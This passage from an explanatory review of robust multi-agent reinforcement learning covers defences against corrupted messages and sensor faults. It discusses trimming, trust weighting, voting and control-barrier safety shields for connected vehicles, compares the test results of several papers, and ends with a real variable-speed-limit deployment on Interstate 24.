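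Matching copies also ensure that two agents either both accept each other's estimates or both reject them. When agents trim values independently, agent A may use B's estimate while B discards A's. B's rewards then count for more than A's, which biases the result even if every remaining value is honest. The guarantee of mutual acceptance or rejection requires a network in which any two agents have either many short paths between them or very few.

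| | Q-learning, April | Actor-critic, September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks allowed at each step | $F$ links in each round, in both directions | $F$ transmissions over both rounds together |
| Matching copies needed | $3F+1$ | $F+1$ |
| Short paths between accepted partners | $6F+1$ | $2F+1$ |
| Links in a suitable network of ten agents, $F=1$ | 42 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Estimates converge to | the optimal values | the same limits as without an attack |

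A short path here is a direct link or a path through one common neighbour. The actor-critic column shows the least redundancy the theorem allows. The link counts follow from Lee and Panagou's construction, which links a core of agents to all the others. For one attacked link, the Q-learning method needs seven core agents and the actor-critic method needs three. Unlike $r$-robustness, the redundancy condition is easy to check, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of agents.

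Forwarding also multiplies the traffic. A core agent in a team of ten normally sends its estimate to nine neighbours. If it also forwards the nine estimates it receives to each of them, it sends up to 90 estimates per step instead of 9. Each estimate is a single number in the Q-learning version, but the actor-critic version has to send much more data because each estimate contains all the parameters of two learned functions.

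Lee and Panagou tested the Q-learning version on ten simulated robots that had to find the best pair for each of six tasks. With one attacked link per round, all the robots learned the best pair every time. An existing trimming method chose the wrong pair for four of the six tasks, although the network met the method's robustness condition.

In the actor-critic test, ten agents learned to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker altered one or two transmissions. The method Lee and Panagou propose reached the same reward under attack as ordinary learning did without one, while trimming and the projection method reached lower rewards. These agents used neural networks, which the convergence proof doesn't cover. Even for linear estimates, the theorem guarantees only that the policies converge to a local equilibrium, as is usual for actor-critic methods.

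The word "fully" in the titles is misleading, because the method fails when an agent lies about its own value. If the agent sends 100 to everyone, its honest neighbours forward 100, and all the copies match. Lee and Panagou state this restriction and point out that learning the exact optimum is generally impossible when the agents themselves may be Byzantine. This is partly because rewards are private, so when an agent reports a high cost, its neighbours can't tell whether it is lying.

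Digital signatures would be a simpler defence against many link attacks, since they let a receiver detect an altered message without comparing copies. They can't replace a message that an attacker has blocked, whereas extra paths can. Neither paper tests signatures as an alternative, so the experiments don't show when the extra links and traffic are worthwhile.

### Messages with a known meaning

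While acting, agents exchange some messages that they can check in much the same way as estimates. For example, vehicles trying to agree on a common speed can each compare their neighbours' reported speeds with their own. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Multi-Agent Resilient Control*, Hou, Wang and colleagues let agents learn how much to trust each neighbour in this kind of task.

In their simpler method, Q-consensus, agent $i$ scores each report from neighbour $j$ by how close it is to agent $i$'s own value:

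$$r_{ij} = e^{-\beta\,|x_j - x_i|}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two agents' values, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The agent moves its trust in the neighbour gradually towards this score, then weights its neighbours by trust. Suppose two neighbours' values stay 0.02 away from the agent's own and a third's stays 0.5 away, with $\beta = 10$. Once trust has settled, the agent gives each close neighbour a weight of about 37%, the distant one about 0.3%, and its own value the remaining 25%.

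Hou and colleagues tested this method and one based on neural networks in a team of ten agents, three of them faulty, whose communication network didn't meet the condition for trimming. The normal agents reached agreement in 92.5% to 100% of 1,000 runs across several mixtures of random and constant faults. In a test with six small vehicles, two moved at random, and the other four still learned to move in the same direction at the same speed.

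Agents can reach agreement without ignoring the faulty one, though. An agent stuck at a constant value can draw all the others to that value, and this counts as success in the test. The same behaviour lets one agent take over consensus-based learning. The success rates are therefore stronger evidence of robustness to random faults than to a neighbour that is consistently wrong.

### Why learned messages are easier to corrupt

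Learned messages have no fixed meaning that a receiver could check. A vehicle can reject a reported speed of 900 km/h, but a list of numbers produced by a neural network has no such obvious limits. The receiver has learned to respond to messages from its training partners, and a false message can be unlike any of the messages it saw in training.

A liar's influence also depends on how the receiver combines messages. CommNet takes a plain average, so each of 19 senders has a weight of 1/19. If a liar multiplies its numbers by 19, it adds as much to the average as an ordinary message would at full weight. Limiting the size of the numbers would prevent this, but a liar could still send misleading numbers within the limit.

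TarMAC's selective weighting helps honest cars pick out relevant messages, but it can also let a liar crowd out the other senders. Suppose 18 honest messages all have a matching score of 0 and the liar designs a signature with a score of 5. The liar's message then gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+18)$, or about 89%.

Trimming isn't a good general solution, because an unusual message may be the one that matters most. If only one car can see a stalled vehicle around a corner, its warning will differ from the other cars' messages. The same problem arises in Q-routing, where honest neighbours report different delivery times because their routes differ.

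### Filtering, training and voting

In their work on adversarial minority influence, Li and colleagues cite earlier papers on attacking and defending agent communication. One is a 2020 paper by Prorok and co-authors on filtering messages with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity and estimates the uncertainty of its prediction. A filter can use such predictions to reject messages that don't fit what the receiver already knows, or to give them less weight.

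A receiver can filter out false messages only if it has other information about what a message should contain. Filtering also produces false alarms. Suppose 1 of 19 messages is false, and a filter removes 90% of false messages and 5% of honest ones. On average, it removes 0.9 false messages and 0.9 honest ones, so half the messages it removes are honest. Such false alarms may explain why cutting links didn't reliably help in BARD-MARL.

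Agents trained with corrupted messages need no separate filter, because they learn how far to rely on communication. How far they should rely on it depends on how often messages are false. At the crossing from the first section, suppose car B goes half the time, and car A receives a message about what B will do. If the message is always true, A can go when B waits and wait when B goes, which earns 2.5 on average. If a share $p$ of messages is false, following them earns $2.5 - 7.5p$. Ignoring them and always waiting earns 1.

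Car A should therefore follow the messages as long as fewer than one in five is false. If every message may be corrupted during training, the car would learn to ignore them and lose 1.5 points per crossing when they are all true. Adversarial training can cause the same over-caution with faulty teammates. Training with false messages at the expected rate avoids this problem, but an attacker can lie at a different rate.

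Voting gives a firmer guarantee if enough senders are honest. The receiver divides its messages into all possible groups of a fixed size, works out which action each group suggests, and chooses the action with the most votes. With $n$ messages, of which $C$ are false, the share of groups of size $k$ that contain only honest messages is

$$\binom{n-C}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For a car that receives 19 messages, honest groups remain in the majority up to these limits:

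| Messages per group | False messages tolerated | Honest senders needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 10 of 19 |
| 2 | 5 | 14 of 19 |
| 4 | 2 | 17 of 19 |

Small groups tolerate more liars but give the policy less information for each vote. A policy that has always received 19 messages may also act poorly when it receives only two, so it has to train with small groups.

The vote can come with a certificate, a guarantee that holds whatever the false messages contain. With groups of two and at most three liars, at most 51 of the 171 groups include a false message. If 60 groups suggest braking, at least 9 of them contain only honest messages. The liars can't have produced that choice alone, although their messages may have given it the most votes.

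Such a certificate doesn't prove that the action is safe. If only one honest car sees the stalled vehicle, its warning appears in 18 of the 171 groups, and the other groups may outvote it. Voting therefore suits teams whose members observe much the same things. When nobody else can confirm what an agent reports, the receiver must risk either believing a lie or ignoring a real warning.

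## What protects cooperating vehicles when sensors or neighbours fail?

A vehicle can check incoming data against the way cars move, and a safety layer can override the vehicle's learned policy when an action looks dangerous. Both reduce collisions in simulation. However, the safety layer's guarantee holds only while its model of the vehicles is accurate and its measurements are recent and correct to within a known error.

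Suppose car A is merging onto a highway from a ramp and receives a position for car B that is several metres too far ahead. A's learned policy then accelerates it into a gap that doesn't exist.

### Checking a position against recent motion

Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, using four simulated connected and automated vehicles (CAVs). Each car observes the position and speed of up to four neighbours and chooses its acceleration. In one replay, a car received the wrong position for a neighbour, didn't brake, and collided two steps later.

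The method adds two parts to MADDPG. The first is a fault injector that trains alongside the cars. It corrupts one randomly chosen car's observation of one randomly chosen neighbour and learns which position and speed errors, within a fixed limit, harm the team's performance most.

The second is a neural network with memory that runs in each car and tracks the neighbours' recent motion. For each neighbour, it estimates the probability that the current data are false and what the true values are likely to be. The policy receives both estimates along with the raw data.

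The check works because cars can't change position abruptly. When a neighbour's reported position shifted forward by 6 m in one step, the network detected the fault at once. It took longer to detect a gradual drift of 1 m in position and 0.4 m/s in speed per step, and by then the reported position was 4 m off.

Over 1,000 episodes, the network found 95.8% of the faults, and 99.6% of its alarms were correct. This is far better than BARD-MARL's results with traffic signals, but the task is easier because physical limits make a car's motion predictable. Reconstruction reduced the average position error from 9.1 m to 3.4 m, which is still most of a car's length.

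The table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision for the best of six training runs. All three methods trained with the fault injector. The last column uses an injector trained against the finished policy.

| | No faults | Random faults | New injector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary MADDPG | 13.1 | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| Improved training, no memory | 10.1 | 19.0 | 15.2 |
| Full method | 2.4 | 10.4 | 10.1 |

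The full method is clearly the safest, but most of its advantage is present even without faults. Random faults raised its collision rate by 8.0 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for ordinary MADDPG. The method therefore improves driving, but these figures don't show that it reduces the effect of faults.

Shi and colleagues call the method's performance close to fault-free because its collision rate under faults averaged 12.5% over all six runs, compared with 11.3% for MADDPG trained and tested without faults. The method's own fault-free rate is a stricter standard, and its best policy collided much more often than that under every kind of fault.

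False data can also slow traffic without causing a crash. In one replay, a car braked because false data made its neighbour appear closer and slower than it was, and two other cars braked in turn. When Shi and colleagues trained cars with random faults only and then tested them against a learned injector, collision rates changed little, but merging took 6% to 8% longer.

Even a 2.4% collision rate would be unacceptable on a real road, although the researchers deliberately made the task hard. They suggest adding a module that checks whether the policy's actions are safe.

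### Overriding a dangerous action

Many such modules use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which measures how far state $x$ is from danger. It is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The module allows an action $u$ only if

$$\dot h(x,u) \;\ge\; -\gamma\,h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition holds at every moment, a car that starts safe stays safe. When the policy picks a forbidden action, the module replaces it with the closest allowed one.

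For a one-dimensional example, let car A follow car B at a distance $d$. A drives at 20 m/s and B at a steady 15 m/s. A should keep 5 m plus the distance it covers in one second, so $h = d - v_A - 5$. If A accelerates at $a$, the margin changes at a rate of $v_B - v_A - a$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the condition becomes

$$a \;\le\; v_B - v_A + 0.2\,h = -5 + 0.2\,h .$$

At a distance of 40 m, $h$ is 15 and A has to brake at 2 m/s² or harder, even if its policy chose to accelerate at 1 m/s². But if A receives a position for B that is 15 m too far ahead, it calculates $h = 30$, and the module lets it accelerate. The module uses the same false position as the policy, so it doesn't detect the error.

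*Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Challenging Scenarios* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) tested a module of this kind, called a safety shield, in the driving simulator CARLA. The shield's following distance also accounts for reaction time and how quickly both cars can brake. Before each decision, the shield removes every action for which no safe control exists. If no actions remain, the car makes an emergency stop.

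In each test, a hazard vehicle ran a red light or braked suddenly. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a collision:

| | No shield | Shield | Shield, no communication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection | 20 | 94 | 44 |
| Highway | 2 | 90 | – |
| Crowded highway | 0 | 78 | 48 |

The shield made a very large difference, partly because the policies were so poor without it. It still left collisions in 6% to 22% of episodes, since an emergency stop isn't necessarily safe for a car that another is about to hit. The last column shows how much the shield depends on information. At the intersection, cars without communication detected the hazard vehicle only when it came into view, often too late.

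### A learned planner with a safe controller

If the maximum size of a car's measurement errors is known, its controller can allow for the worst one. A robust control barrier function requires the condition to hold for every true state within a distance $\epsilon$ of the measured one. For example, a car that allows for errors of 15 m treats a reported distance of 55 m as 40 m and brakes. It brakes even when the true distance is 55 m and it could safely accelerate.

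*Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) uses this condition in a two-level design called Safe-RMM. A learned policy at the upper level decides whether to change lanes or what throttle to use. A predictive controller at the lower level plans steering and acceleration over a short horizon, subject to the robust condition.

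They tested it in CARLA with human-driven cars that ran red lights or braked suddenly. Some tests had no errors in the positions and speeds of other vehicles, and others had speed errors and position errors of up to about 5.5 m. The table combines four test conditions, for 200 episodes per scenario. The return rewards speed and progress towards the destination.

| | Intersection: collisions | Return | Highway: collisions | Return |
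| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned policy, no shield | 140 | 146 | 145 | 74 |
| Learned policy with earlier shield | 7 | 65 | 5 | 58 |
| Rule-based planner, robust controller | 8 | 113 | – | – |
| Safe-RMM | 0 | 162 | 0 | 165 |

The earlier shield prevented most collisions, but it reduced the return by more than half at the intersection and by almost a quarter on the highway. Safe-RMM had no collisions and avoided this loss. A version without the extra training for uncertainty also had no collisions, so that training wasn't necessary for safety in these tests. The training improved the return by about 4% at the intersection and not at all on the highway.

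Zero collisions in 400 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.7%. The third row gives a stronger reason for doubt, because the rule-based planner also worked with a robust predictive controller, yet its cars collided eight times, including twice in tests without any errors. The controller evidently can't prevent a collision in every situation a planner creates. Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues also penalize their policy during training whenever the controller finds no solution, so they expect such situations.

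### Looking ahead until every car has stopped

A controller can run out of safe options because brakes have limits. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) shows that a barrier condition that checks only one step ahead may require braking too late. For example, a car approaching a stationary one at 50 km/h needs 16 m to stop if it can brake at 6 m/s². If the condition lets the gap shrink by up to 20% per tenth of a second, it first requires braking when the gap is 7 m and a collision is unavoidable.

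Their remedy checks what would happen if every car braked as hard as possible along its route. Let $B(x_k)$ be the smallest clearance that would occur before all cars had stopped. The filter allows an action only if

$$B(x_{k+1}) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k),$$

where $\lambda$ limits how quickly this clearance may shrink. Full braking always meets the condition, so the filter never runs out of allowed actions. Each car computes its own action after a single broadcast of positions, speeds and routes, and the cars divide the available clearance between them in advance.

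Xu and colleagues prove that no collision occurs at any control step, whatever the learned policy does. The proof requires that:

- the cars move exactly as the model predicts;
- they start in a state from which braking can still prevent a collision, and any car that joins later preserves this;
- all automated cars cooperate and exchange correct data without delay or loss.

The guarantee doesn't cover the merging example because the faulty position breaks the last condition. The filter solves the problem of limited brakes, but a car would still need error margins or a check like the one Shi and colleagues propose.

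In simulations based on recorded traffic at a German roundabout, cars with this filter had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than that of the 1,264 human drivers. But the filter doesn't guarantee that cars make progress. Two cars stopped nose to nose are safe by this definition even if neither ever gets through. Error margins make blocking more likely. If a merging car has to allow for 5 m of error in the position of each car, ahead and behind, it needs a gap 10 m longer, which may not appear in dense traffic.

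Designers can reduce how often the filter intervenes by using barrier values as a training reward. In tests at an intersection, *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) reports more stable learning with such a reward than with rewards based on distance or time to collision. For safety, how far ahead the reward looks matters more. In tests without a filter, Xu and colleagues found 0.86 collisions per kilometre after training with a time-to-collision reward, 0.71 with a one-step barrier reward and 0.05 with their own reward, which looks further ahead. On a road layout the cars hadn't trained on, the rate with that reward was 0.59, so training can't replace the filter.

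### A fleet with deliberately slow vehicles

A fleet can also fail without a collision if some vehicles waste time. Francos, Garces and Gil (2025), in *Provably Stable Multi-Agent Routing with Bounded-Delay Adversaries in the Decision Loop*, consider taxis that a central dispatcher assigns to passengers. An adversarial taxi completes its trips but takes up to $\Delta$ extra minutes to reach the passenger and up to $\Delta$ more to reach the destination. The dispatcher doesn't know which taxis are adversarial.

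The fleet is stable if the number of waiting requests doesn't keep growing. Francos and colleagues prove that this holds if the number of taxis $N$ satisfies

$$N \;\ge\; \lambda_r D_{\max} + 2\Delta\,\lambda_r F_{\max}.$$

Here $\lambda_r$ is the average number of new requests per minute, $D_{\max}$ is an upper estimate of the average time an honest taxi needs per request, and $F_{\max}$ is the largest share of adversarial taxis. The first term is the work that arrives each minute, and the second is the time that adversarial taxis can waste.

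With data from San Francisco, $\lambda_r$ is 1.02 and $D_{\max}$ is about 33.9 minutes, so an honest fleet needs 35 taxis. If 40% are adversarial and each delay is 15 minutes, the fleet needs 47. At that share, 14 of the original 35 taxis would be adversarial. The larger fleet has only seven more honest taxis than that, so the operator doesn't have to add an honest taxi for every adversarial one. In simulated 12-hour periods, fleets of the recommended size kept the backlog under control.

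The guarantee covers two fixed dispatching rules, random assignment and minimizing service time, but not a learned routing policy. It also requires a known limit on the delay, a known maximum share of adversaries and a steady pattern of requests. It doesn't cover a taxi that accepts a passenger and never arrives, unless the operator removes that taxi in time. Even a stable fleet may keep passengers waiting a long time, because the theorem limits only the growth of the backlog.

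### Scale models and a real highway

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulation, where data usually arrive instantly. Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested learned policies on one-tenth-scale cars that share data over Wi-Fi. They trained the policies with delayed messages and widened the safety margins of a barrier-based shield to allow for old data.

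In simulations where messages were two steps old, Safe-RMM, which doesn't account for delays, had 15 collisions in 50 episodes. The new method had two collisions with the same kind of controller. Without its shield, and with a simpler controller, it had 42. Outdated positions can therefore cause collisions even with the protection used in the earlier tests, which had none.

In tests on scale-model tracks with zero, one and two obstacles, the new method had no collisions, Safe-RMM had 0, 1 and 2, and the new method without its shield had 1, 2 and 3. This is weak evidence, because Smith and colleagues don't report how many runs the counts cover. Each method's counts are also identical on two quite different tracks, which would be an unusual coincidence.

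Communication also reduced how often the shield intervened, from 18.7% to 11.4%. But the delay in the laboratory was only 10 to 20 milliseconds, while Smith and colleagues expect 50 to 200 milliseconds in real vehicle networks. A car at 30 m/s travels 6 m in 200 milliseconds.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023) described real-world use of multi-agent reinforcement learning in vehicles as still at an early stage. One system that uses the method has run on a real highway, but it controls speed-limit signs instead of vehicles. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on its 67 sign controllers along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The system started in March 2024 and made about 35 million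 decisions in six months. It blocks invalid actions before they reach the signs and has several other safeguards.

Preliminary data show a 26% lower crash rate and 50% fewer secondary crashes (those that result from an earlier crash). This is good evidence that learned agents can work on a real road within fixed limits. But human drivers still steer and brake there, so a wrong speed limit is much less dangerous than a wrong position in an automated merge.
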